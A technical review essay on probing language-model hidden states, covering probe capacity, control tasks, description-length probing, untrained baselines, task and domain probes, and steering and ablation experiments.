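In the example, the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 bits to 1. Mutual information could never rise in this way. Usable information is therefore a better measure of what a model's layers contribute, and a linear probe's accuracy is a rough guide to usable information. However, the amount of usable information depends on the choice of V.

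### How strong should a probe be?

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the strongest probe available, because a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the representation, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a probe succeeds because the representation encodes a property or because the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in terms of information, there is no difference between the two.

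Hewitt and Liang worry that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. Its success would then reflect the probe more than the model. They prefer probes that do well on the real task but badly on an arbitrary one, and in their experiments most of these were linear.

The two sides largely measure different things. The strongest probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present, but Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem implies that this quantity is uninformative about the model. They acknowledge this in calling for a more formal definition of "ease of extraction". The case for simple probes seems stronger for claims about the model, although theory doesn't determine how simple a probe should be. Belinkov describes a compromise from later work, which is to report accuracy over a range of probe sizes.

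Chen and colleagues' linear and two-layer probes did about equally well on the three broad domains, so the choice between them matters little there. On the seven mathematical subfields, the two-layer probe did slightly better. Its lead could come from structure in the vectors that a linear probe can't use, or from rules that the larger probe learned during its own training.

Pimentel and colleagues also offer a way to measure what context adds. They choose a function c that discards part of the representation and compute the gain:

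gain = I(h; Y) − I(c(h); Y)

In the experiments, the control c kept only the identity of each word. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. On labelling grammatical relations, they gave a higher estimate in every language tested, but contained at most 12% more information than the control.

In a domain study, c could reduce a prompt to its word counts. If a word-count classifier had a loss of 0.10 bits and a hidden-state probe had a loss of 0.05 bits, the estimated gain would be 0.05 bits out of a possible 1.2.

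### How easily could a linear probe memorise the training set?

A linear probe may seem too simple to memorise anything, but the vectors in these models are very long. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for the probability that a flat boundary can separate N points under a random two-way labelling. For points with d coordinates it is

P = [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)] / 2^(N−1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is also the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 coin flips. For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 7/8. Of the 16 possible labellings, only the two "exactly one" patterns from the earlier example defeat a straight line.

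Chen and colleagues had 4,165 training prompts. In 4,164 coin flips the expected number of heads is 2,082, with a standard deviation of about 32. Qwen3-8B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, while 2,048 is a usual width for models with one or two billion weights. The results are:

| Coordinates per vector | Probability that a random two-way labelling is separable |
|---|---|
| 64 | Practically 0 |
| 2,048 | 15% |
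| 4,096 | Practically 1 |

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no more than d of them lie on any one flat surface of d − 1 dimensions. Duplicate prompts would violate this assumption, but clustering alone would not. The formula gives only the probability that a separating boundary exists, and training may stop long before it finds one. Even so, perfect training accuracy on Qwen3-8B would be almost no evidence that the labels correspond to anything in the vectors. A two-layer probe with millions of weights has even more freedom to fit arbitrary labels.

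Perfect training scores are common in any case. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, expect most probes to reach almost perfect training accuracy. They suggest using a textbook bound to decide how much data a probe needs. For accuracy, the bound on the gap between the trained probe and the best possible one is

√(2 ln(2F/δ) / n)

where F is the number of different probes that training could produce, n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance of error. A two-label linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has 4,097 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, F is 2³² raised to the power 4,097. With 4,165 prompts and δ at 5%, the bound is 6.6. Accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so it guarantees nothing. (The worked example that Zhu and colleagues give multiplies 2³² by the number of weights instead of raising it to that power, which makes the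 bound look far tighter than it is.)

Testing on new prompts is a much better check. A probe that had only memorised its training prompts would do no better than chance on new ones, but most of Chen and colleagues' probes correctly labelled over 99% of thousands of new prompts. This rules out memorisation as the main explanation, though the results could still be confounded by a cue that the training and test prompts share.

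Two other observations count against memorising. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) argues that a probe's capacity matters less when researchers take the difference between two class averages and apply it to a separate set of examples. VecStat is similar in that it compares averages without any fitting, and it also labels nearly all familiar prompts correctly.

The other comes from a control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which projects each hidden state onto 64 random directions before training the probe. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on 64 coordinates has practically no chance of fitting random labels for 4,165 prompts. If a domain probe still scored close to 100% after this projection, even its training accuracy would be good evidence of a real pattern.

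### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging:

1. Assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, keeping the overall frequencies realistic. "Dog" might become a preposition.
2. Relabel every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the random tags.
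4. Test it on new sentences. Apart from lucky guesses, it can be right only about words that appeared in training.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

They ran this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
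| Two-layer, 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 intermediate units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but by more than 20 on the arbitrary one, so its small lead on the real task is weak evidence of anything non-linear in ELMo. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help, but using far fewer intermediate units did.

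Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to sentences. Prompts raise the same difficulty because, unlike words, most of them don't recur. If every prompt gets its own random label, training can't help the probe label a new prompt, so control accuracy stays at chance however large the probe is. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this on three synthetic tasks. With labels shuffled across sequences, control probes stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline, while the real probes scored between 94% and 100%. Such a control can reveal leaks between training and test data, but it can't measure how much a probe could memorise.

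A control for prompts needs a feature that recurs across them, and the final token is an obvious candidate. An experimenter would assign each possible final token a random domain, relabel all the prompts accordingly, and train and test as before. However, GSM8K problems usually end with a question mark, so a single random draw would decide the label of almost half the training set, and the experimenter would have to average the results over many draws. The control would also be easier for Tail-MLP, which uses the final token's vector, than for Avg-MLP, so comparing their selectivity would be unfair.

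It seems better to design the control around the most important confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control assigns each position one random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

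For domain probes, the equivalent of position is the source dataset. Suppose an experimenter has twelve datasets, four from each of three domains. There are 5,775 ways to divide them into three groups of four, and only one matches the domains. The experimenter would train probes on a sample of the other groupings. If these probes were as accurate as the real domain probe on new prompts from the same datasets, the domain probe's accuracy would show only that it can tell datasets apart.

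Chen and colleagues' training data does not allow this test. Each label has only one dataset, so reassigning the three labels merely renames the classes. Any probe would be as accurate on the reassigned labels as on the original ones, and its selectivity would be zero.

Selectivity also has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The random tags depend on word identity, which the vectors contain, so the control task is easier when word identity is easier to read from them.

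A highly selective probe can also rely on a surface cue. For example, a probe that detects answer options could score very well on the real domain labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong for domain labels.

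*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions, sets a better standard. Its labels are defined by a difference between two sets of items, so it requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. Probes trained on domain labels that come from datasets need the same two controls.

### How much data does the probe need?

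Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. With K labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total is

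L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels.

Suppose Alice has the domain labels of 4,165 prompts and sends the first 65 uncompressed, at 1.585 bits each. With one model's vectors, the probe's loss then falls immediately to 0.05 bits per label, and she sends about 308 bits in total. With another model's vectors, the loss stays at 1 bit per label for the next 2,000 prompts before falling to 0.05, and she sends about 2,208 bits. Both probes could end up at 99% accuracy, but the domain is much harder to learn from the second set of vectors.

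On ELMo's word embeddings, Voita and Titov's probe predicted Hewitt and Liang's random tags more accurately (96.3%) than real parts of speech (93.7%). Accuracy alone would suggest that the embeddings encode the random tags better. Description length, for which lower is better, sensibly favoured the real tags, with 173,000 bits against 302,000 for the random ones. It favoured the real tags in all ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried, while accuracy did so in only two.

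A second version of the method removes unneeded units from the probe during training. It kept 33 to 75 units in each intermediate layer for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random tags.

This measure would be useful for domain probes because it could separate models that all score 99%. It requires only retraining the probe on growing subsets of the data, whereas Chen and colleagues report accuracy only for probes trained on the full set. But a short description is no evidence that the probe uses anything deeper than layout, because a probe could learn a regular surface cue from a few examples.

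### What would an untrained network score?

A further control is to run the same prompts through a network of the same design whose weights are random. It has learned nothing about language, so whatever a probe can read from it comes from the text and the architecture. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. The table gives four of the seven properties they tested, using the first layer above the embeddings:

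| Property | Accuracy, embeddings only | Accuracy, untrained layer | Accuracy, trained layer | Bits, untrained layer | Bits, trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 294,000 | 192,000 |
| Named entities | 92.3% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 35,000 | 27,000 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% | 365,000 | 212,000 |
| Relations between phrases | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 11,800 | 8,800 |

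For parts of speech, the random layer provides about two-thirds of the improvement over the embeddings just by mixing in information from neighbouring words. Training matters much more for semantic roles (who did what to whom).

A domain probe would probably do very well on an untrained network, because random vectors preserve word counts well. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. Suppose we average the embeddings of 100 different tokens in a prompt, each a random vector of length 1. The dot product of this average with one token's embedding is about 0.01 if the token is in the prompt and about 0 if it isn't, with random noise of about 0.0016. A linear probe could therefore detect individual words from the average of random embeddings. Random layers on top would blur this signal but wouldn't necessarily destroy it.

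If a probe on an untrained Qwen3-8B also reached 99% accuracy on familiar prompts, the 99% reached on the trained model would not be evidence of anything the model had learned. The comparison would be more informative on MATH500, where training could make a larger difference.

A small trained model can serve a similar purpose. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a probe on a model with 70 billion weights to predict whether a prompt will set off an unusual kind of response. The probe's balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was between 0.83 and 0.87 over the later layers. An identical probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which never produced such responses, reached 0.72. Much of the larger model's score could therefore be obtained from the prompts themselves, and only the remaining gap could reflect something specific to that model. When probes classify domains, scores on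 the 1-billion-weight Llama models are already near perfect on familiar prompts, which leaves almost no room for such a gap.

Chen and colleagues do not report a control task, shuffled labels, description lengths or an untrained network. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues do not report label accuracy, so a control task's accuracy cannot be subtracted from it. Most of the missing controls would take little compute. Shuffled labels and description lengths need only the saved vectors and more training runs of a small probe, and the untrained network needs one more pass over about 11,000 prompts.

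## Do hidden states carry the requested task as well as the subject matter?

Hidden states carry the requested task to some extent. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues trained linear probes to answer three yes-or-no questions about what a prompt asks for. The probes answered all three correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of new prompts, most of which came from sets where the subject gave no clue to the answers. However, a classifier using only word counts reached 83%, and the probes made many more mistakes when the wording was misleading. None of the three questions separates a request for code from a request for a calculation.

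### When the dataset gives away the task

Ordinary benchmark data can't show whether a probe detects the task, because each dataset usually has one subject, one layout and one kind of request. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark had to score 100% too, because each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark.

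Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of format. They predicted each hidden state from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, which is chance level, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

But the subtraction practically guarantees that result. Removing each benchmark's average vector gives the three groups the same average, so a linear probe can't reach a lower loss than guessing would. This would happen even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. The experiment therefore shows only that these data can't separate the two explanations, not that format is the right one.

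### Eight requests about one library

Choo and colleagues designed much of their data to avoid this problem. They describe a request along three axes:

- Source: does it need information from outside the prompt and the model's stable knowledge?
- Transformation: does it need a calculation, comparison, ranking or similar processing?
- World Effect: does it ask for a change to something, such as a booking or a payment?

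The answers define eight classes, and Choo and colleagues call the scheme TACIT. They then built scenario families, each with eight requests about one situation, one request per class. The instructions for the model that wrote the requests include an example about a community library, shortened here:

| Outside information? | Transformation? | Change? | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Read back a closing time that the prompt states |
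| No | Yes | No | Add up three printing charges that the prompt states |
| No | No | Yes | Save a new email address to the user's profile |
| No | Yes | Yes | Add two late fees and pay the total |
| Yes | No | No | Look up the status of a reserved book |
| Yes | Yes | No | Count the reservations that expire before Friday |
| Yes | No | Yes | Reserve the first free study room tomorrow afternoon |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Find the free slot closest to noon and reserve it |

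A classifier that could detect only that a prompt was about a library would have to guess the row, so it would get all three answers right one time in eight (12.5%).

GPT-5-mini wrote 210 such families in 25 subject areas, including banking, flights and smart homes. These families supplied 800 of the 1,600 training queries. The other 800 came mostly from benchmarks, where class and source tend to correlate. For example, trivia questions supplied one class and GSM8K problems another. Of the 920 test queries, 320 come from new families in subject areas that the training families cover, 400 from five areas they don't cover, and 200 from other benchmarks.

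For each axis, Choo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at every layer, using the vector of the prompt's last token, and picked the best layer on 160 further queries. They also trained three classifiers on the text alone. One used counts of words and word pairs, one added short character sequences, and one used vectors from E5, a small text encoder. In the table, a query counts as correct only if all three answers are right (all figures are percentages):

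| Method | Best layers for Source, Transformation and World Effect | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, probes | 14, 7 and 16 of 32 | 94.02 | 60.45 |
| Qwen 3 8B, probes | 36, 20 and 26 of 36 | 92.50 | 62.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B, probes | 23, 10 and 23 of 42 | 94.78 | 60.91 |
| Mistral 7B, probes | 20, 8 and 22 of 32 | 92.50 | 58.18 |
| Word counts | – | 83.26 | 38.64 |
| Words and characters | – | 85.98 | 35.91 |
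| E5 encoder | – | 84.13 | 37.27 |

The main test combines scenario queries with benchmark queries, and the weakest probes made 69 errors on it. Even if all 69 were among the 720 scenario queries, accuracy on those queries would be 90%, far above the 12.5% achievable from the subject matter alone. So the hidden states contain information about the request that a topic detector would lack.

In every model, the Transformation probe is most accurate at an earlier layer than the World Effect and Source probes. But the best layers are less informative than they look, because they were chosen on 160 queries, where a single query changes accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. For example, Llama's Source probe at layer 14 beat the probes at layers 16 to 23 by one query.

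On the same 160 queries, probes on the first layer scored 90.0% on Source, 92.5% on Transformation and 86.9% on World Effect, compared with 99.4% for each at its best layer. The chat template ends every prompt with the same token, so after one layer the last token's vector can hold little more than a weighted mixture of the prompt's individual words. Individual words therefore account for much of the accuracy, and the later layers account for most of the rest.

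### Cues in the generated requests

Word counts do so well because GPT-5-mini had instructions to keep words such as "cheapest", "latest", "count" and "compare" out of requests that need no transformation. This rule follows from the definitions, since finding the cheapest flight means comparing prices, but it also makes those words strong predictors of the label. Choo and colleagues tried to limit other cues, for example by rotating eight sentence forms among the classes so that no class always appeared as a question.

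The code they published for planning the requests seems to have introduced a new cue, which they don't mention. For every request that needs a transformation, it picks one of eight kinds of calculation from a list, at position

(4b + t) mod 8

where b is the number of the scenario family and t appears to run from 0 to 3 over the four classes that need a transformation. Since 4b mod 8 is always 0 or 4, each class only ever gets two of the eight kinds:

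| Outside information? | Change? | Kinds of calculation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Arithmetic; sums and averages |
| No | Yes | Counts; dates and durations |
| Yes | No | Comparisons; unit conversions |
| Yes | Yes | Conditions; rankings |

If this is the code they ran, a probe that recognised a ranking could answer all three questions correctly without detecting whether the request needs outside information. Testing on new subject areas wouldn't reveal this, because the same plan would apply to them.

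This cue can't explain the whole result, though. Llama's probes averaged 95.2% on the four classes without a transformation, which have no calculation that could identify them, and 92.8% on the other four.

Choo and colleagues also report that the three probe directions in Llama are almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.02. They rightly don't treat this as proof that the model represents the three properties separately, because random directions in a space this large would have cosines of about the same size.

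### Misleading wording

The 220 misleading queries are a harder test. GPT-5 wrote each one so that a phrase suggests the wrong answer on one axis, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled it without seeing the intended labels. One query gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock", then asks for that number. The title suggests a live lookup, but the prompt already contains the answer.

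On these queries, Llama's probes got all three answers right 60.45% of the time, against 35.91% to 38.64% for the text classifiers. Accuracy on the axis that each query targets shows where the probes are strong:

| Targeted axis | Queries | Llama probe | Word counts | E5 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 77 | 72.73 | 61.04 | 55.84 |
| Transformation | 70 | 67.14 | 44.29 | 55.71 |
| World Effect | 73 | 97.26 | 79.45 | 75.34 |

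The World Effect row is the study's strongest evidence. In one of the examples that guided GPT-5, the user quotes a note with an instruction to delete a file but asks only to see the file's path. A word count can't distinguish a quoted verb from a request, but the probe made only two mistakes on the 73 queries that target World Effect. The last token's vector must therefore contain some information about a verb's role in the prompt.

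The probes for the other two axes, Source and Transformation, did much worse. Their error rates on the misleading queries were about ten and twelve times higher, respectively, than on the main test, so these probes rely heavily on cues that the misleading queries reverse.

Misleading phrases don't explain all the errors. Llama's probes got the targeted axis right in 174 of the 220 queries, but all three axes right in only 133. In the other 41, they got a different axis wrong, one the misleading phrase did not target. These queries must also differ from the training data in some other way. They may no longer pair each class with its usual kinds of calculation.

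For each misleading query, Choo and colleagues also generated a partner that keeps the topic and most of the wording but changes the answer on one axis. The partner of the file query, for example, asks the assistant to delete the file. They don't report results for these partners because, they say, the change of label makes the two accuracies hard to compare. But the pairs would be a good test of whether hidden states carry the requested task. If a probe labeled both queries in every pair correctly, neither the topic nor the shared wording could explain its success.

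Choo and colleagues label World Effect by the explicit verb, so "find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user obviously means to book one. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the probe identifies what the sentence literally requests. An operator who wants to know the user's aim would need different labels.

### Can the models state what the probes detect?

The models did much worse than the probes when Choo and colleagues asked them for the labels directly, using a prompt with the full definitions and four worked examples. Gemma's answers were right on all three axes for 69.46% of the main test queries, Llama's for 68.04%, Qwen's for 59.67% and Mistral's for 54.35%. These scores are 25 to 38 percentage points below those of the probes.

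Most of the accuracy gap between Llama's stated answers and the probe comes from Source, where the stated answers were 78.80% correct and the probe was 97.28% correct. On World Effect, the two were nearly equal, at 98.04% and 99.24%.

Choo and colleagues call this pattern "structured but silent", which suggests that the model has the answer but fails to express it. A simpler explanation is that the Source labels follow conventions that are hard to learn from four examples. Sending $250 to Rachel is labelled as needing no outside information, because the prompt names the recipient and the amount, but booking a hotel in Paris for given dates is labelled as needing it, because someone has to search for a hotel. The probes had 1,600 labelled examples from which to learn these conventions.

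Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or further training might narrow the gap. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on the same 1,600 queries to state the labels. It would also test the model's stated answers on the misleading queries, on which Choo and colleagues tested only the probes.

### Tool use and answer format

Other studies have probed for a narrower property of the task, whether it needs a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models for probes on hidden states taken before the first token of the reply.

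Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define tool necessity separately for each model. They ran each model on every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. By this standard, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of the paper's arithmetic problems and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 52%. The same text can therefore have different labels for different models, so no single text classifier could be right for all of them.

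Linear probes predicted this label moderately well on arithmetic for most of the models, but less well on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The arithmetic result could reflect a surface feature such as number length, since long numbers make a problem harder and are visible in the text.

Hidden states also reflect the answer format a prompt calls for. Torti and colleagues sorted prompts into multiple-choice and free-form, then examined the nearest neighbours of prompts whose own dataset was missing from the training data. With vectors from a text encoder, 76.4% of the neighbours had the same answer format as the prompt on one benchmark and 58.9% on another. With last-token states from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 99.9% and 90.2%.

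Answer format explains a good part of the advantage that hidden states had over the text encoder in Torti and colleagues' routing tests. When they restricted the encoder to neighbours with the right format, it closed 92% of the gap on the first benchmark but only 27% on the second. Answer format is part of the task, but when a prompt lists options, the format is also obvious from the layout.

Instruction tuning doesn't seem to be necessary for any of this. The linear probe in *Patches of Nonlinearity* that separated instructions for different tasks also worked on base models. (Research on task vectors, which the next section covers, asks whether models act on such information.)

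### Traces of four subjects

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues labelled prompts by subject: mathematics, biomedicine, law or humanities. For each prompt they took the last token's vector at every layer and computed the spread of its coordinates,

σ = √[ (1/d) Σ (aᵢ − μ)² ]

where a₁ to a_d are the coordinates and μ is their mean. In a model with 32 layers, this gives a trace of 32 numbers. The traces for different subjects followed different paths in several models, although mathematics and biomedicine overlapped and the separation in Llama2-7B was much less clear. In Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, the traces varied between datasets in the early layers and settled from about layer 16.

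They take this consistency to suggest that hidden states capture "fundamental domain characteristics rather than superficial textual features". But they warn in their limitations section that the clusters "might not generalize to other datasets sharing the same domain label". If so, the traces may reflect the dataset as much as the domain.

The caution seems right. When the mean of the coordinates is close to zero, σ is approximately the vector's length divided by √d, so like NormStat it measures length and ignores direction. Each dataset also has its own template in the examples that Hipolito Garcia and colleagues print. GSM8K problems, for instance, sit between "Q:" and "A:", while MMLU questions have a list of options. Some of the law prompts are long excerpts from court opinions. Subject, source and template therefore change together, and we can't tell from a stable trace which of them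 matters.

### A router that gains by ignoring the domain

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also used a classifier on Phi-3-mini's hidden states to choose between models. They assigned mathematics to a version of Phi-3-mini tuned for mathematics, biomedicine to a medical version, and law and humanities to the original. They trained the classifier on 4,000 MMLU questions with subject labels. The table gives the share of questions that the chosen models answered correctly, with averages recomputed from the six scores:

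| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | CaseHOLD | MedMCQA | USMLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned model for each domain | 0.400 | 0.057 | 0.683 | 0.487 | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.352 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.560 | 0.144 | 0.665 | 0.492 | 0.270 | 0.241 | 0.395 |
| DeBERTa, a fine-tuned text encoder | 0.395 | 0.060 | 0.668 | 0.487 | 0.261 | 0.228 | 0.350 |
| Semantic Router | 0.374 | 0.064 | 0.658 | 0.480 | 0.248 | 0.255 | 0.347 |
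| Classifier on DeBERTa's hidden states | 0.183 | 0.086 | 0.630 | 0.480 | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.313 |
| Classification by full generation | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.648 | 0.480 | 0.257 | 0.232 | 0.301 |

The Semantic Router, which compares a prompt with stored examples, has a published average of 0.336 and a published change of −9.2% from the first row. Its six scores actually average 0.3465, a drop of 1.6%. The hidden-state classifier's gain of 12.3% is correct as a relative figure and amounts to 4.3 percentage points. About 95% of that gain comes from GSM8K and MATH. On the other four datasets, the average rises from 0.414 to 0.417.

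To reach 0.560 on GSM8K, where the mathematics model scored 0.400, the hidden-state classifier must have sent at least 16% of the problems elsewhere, since each diverted problem can add at most one correct answer. The true share is probably much higher. If the other model solved 70% of the problems and the diverted ones were of ordinary difficulty, the share s would satisfy

0.40(1 − s) + 0.70s = 0.56

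which makes s about 53%. DeBERTa stays within 1.5 points of the first row on every dataset, as one would expect from an accurate domain classifier, and it gains nothing.

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues suggest that the tuned models overfitted and that hidden states capture richer information about domains. Another possible explanation is that the classifier mislabelled many problems. Its mathematics examples were multiple-choice questions, quite unlike GSM8K's word problems. If it labelled the word problems as humanities, the original Phi-3-mini would have answered them, and it may have been better at them than the mathematics version.

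The paper doesn't report a baseline that uses the original model for every prompt, which would be the obvious check. Unless the classifier can match individual problems to the models that solve them, at least one of the other models must score 0.560 or more on GSM8K by itself.

Their layer results have the same weakness. Routing did not beat the assigned models until the classifier received layers 1 to 26, and it did best with all 32. But better domain labels would have moved the GSM8K score back towards 0.400, so these results don't show which layers represent the domain most clearly.

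This study can't show whether hidden states distinguish two requests about the same subject, because its labels are subjects. Chen and colleagues' experiment can't show this either, because its code class consisted of finished solutions. Scenario families can, but only for the distinctions in their labels. The TACIT definitions don't mention writing code, so the request for a program that computes a circle's area would have to share a class with either arithmetic problems or trivia questions. Testing whether hidden states mark it as a coding request would require a family in which the same circle appears in a request for a program, a request for a number and a question about the history of geometry.

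## Does the model use what the probe reads?

No published study seems to have tested whether models use the information that lets a probe tell general text, mathematics and code apart. A probe's accuracy shows that the domain is readable from the hidden states, but the model might write the same replies without that information. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes too. Such experiments on related properties have had mixed results. A direction that identifies code documentation almost perfectly had little effect on the text models wrote when they were steered along it. Copying a vector that represents a task, such as giving a word's opposite, can make a model perform that task.

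### How information can be readable and do nothing

Suppose a final-layer vector has two coordinates, and the model uses only the first to compute its next-token scores. If the second is 1 for code and 0 for mathematics, a probe can classify every prompt correctly by reading it. Setting that coordinate to zero would make the probe label every prompt as mathematics but would not change the model's output.

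A similar limitation applies to Chen and colleagues' averaging probes, which read vectors from the last block. No attention follows that block, so each token's vector can affect only the scores for the next token. In a 300-token prompt, the first 299 vectors that Avg-MLP averages predict tokens the user has already written. Those predictions are not used, so only the last vector affects the reply.

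The model may still use the domain, because the same information may be present in earlier layers, where attention can carry it to the last token. An experiment therefore has to intervene in those layers or measure something other than the reply.

### Removing, adding and copying

Researchers mostly use three interventions. Write h for a hidden state and v for a direction of length 1:

- removal: h becomes h − (h · v) v
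- steering: h becomes h + a v, where a sets the strength
- patching: h from one prompt replaces h at the same layer in another prompt

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removal gives (0, 4), and steering with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4). Removal tests whether the model needs the direction, and steering tests whether moving h along it is enough to change the output. Patching changes the whole vector, so it is harder to tell which property caused a change in the output.

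*From Behavior to Mechanism* reports an experiment that removed a direction predicting an unusual kind of response in a model with 70 billion weights. The experimenters removed it at all 80 layers, because later layers can otherwise restore it. This reduced those responses from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50, and from 23 to 5 when they fitted the direction on the other half of their data. Removing a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23.

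Removing a random direction is a lenient comparison, though, because it takes away almost nothing. In a space with d coordinates, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/d of a vector's squared length, which is about 0.02% for the 4,096 coordinates of Qwen3-8B. A fitted direction can account for far more, so removing it might do some harm whatever it represents.

### The origin of the argument

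Two papers from 2021 showed that a model may not use information that a probe can read from it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They chose training data in which a property such as verb tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the answer. Probes could still read the property from the models' sentence vectors, partly because the models' initial word vectors already contained it.

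Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Amnesic Probing*, which removes a property and measures what the model loses. They worked mainly with BERT:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.
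4. Measure how much worse BERT has become at predicting missing words.

A probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much removing that property's information would harm BERT's predictions. For example, probes could identify phrase boundaries well, but removing that information hardly affected the predictions, whereas removing part-of-speech information made them much worse.

The main objection is that removal can destroy other information. Features in a hidden state usually aren't at right angles to one another. If a useful feature has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction v, removing v shortens that feature by 20%. Repeating the procedure can remove hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, which could destroy a lot of other information even if the model never used the property.

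To control for this, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its later part to see whether its predictions recovered. Both controls help, but random directions are less likely than fitted ones to overlap with useful features, and retraining could repair other kinds of damage.

Removing the information can also wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. If the output stays the same, the model may have a second copy, perhaps in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or a later layer may recompute the information from the tokens.

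### Near-perfect detection, almost no steering

PoolBench, Agarwal's comparison of pooling methods, also includes a steering test. For each property, Agarwal subtracted the mean vector of passages without it from the mean vector of passages with it. She added this difference to the hidden states while the model wrote, using ten prompts at each of twelve strengths. A fine-tuned BERT classifier then counted the output tokens that expressed the property. The measure, steered concept prevalence, is

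(count with steering − count without steering) / number of output tokens

so 0.05 means five more such tokens in every hundred. The table gives results for directions built from averaged vectors:

| Property | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, steering | Gemma-2-9B, AUROC | Gemma-2-9B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code documentation | 0.999 | −0.003 | 1.000 | −0.001 |
| Academic tone | 1.000 | +0.044 | 1.000 | −0.067 |
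| Bureaucratic style | 1.000 | −0.095 | 1.000 | −0.004 |
| Causation | 0.408 | −0.015 | 0.415 | +0.017 |

Averaged over the pooling methods, steering towards code documentation changed the measure by −0.0025 in Llama, +0.0004 in Gemma and −0.0007 in Mistral-7B. No method changed it by as much as 0.01 in any model. This is the closest published result to a steering test of the code domain, and it gives no sign that the direction affects what the models write.

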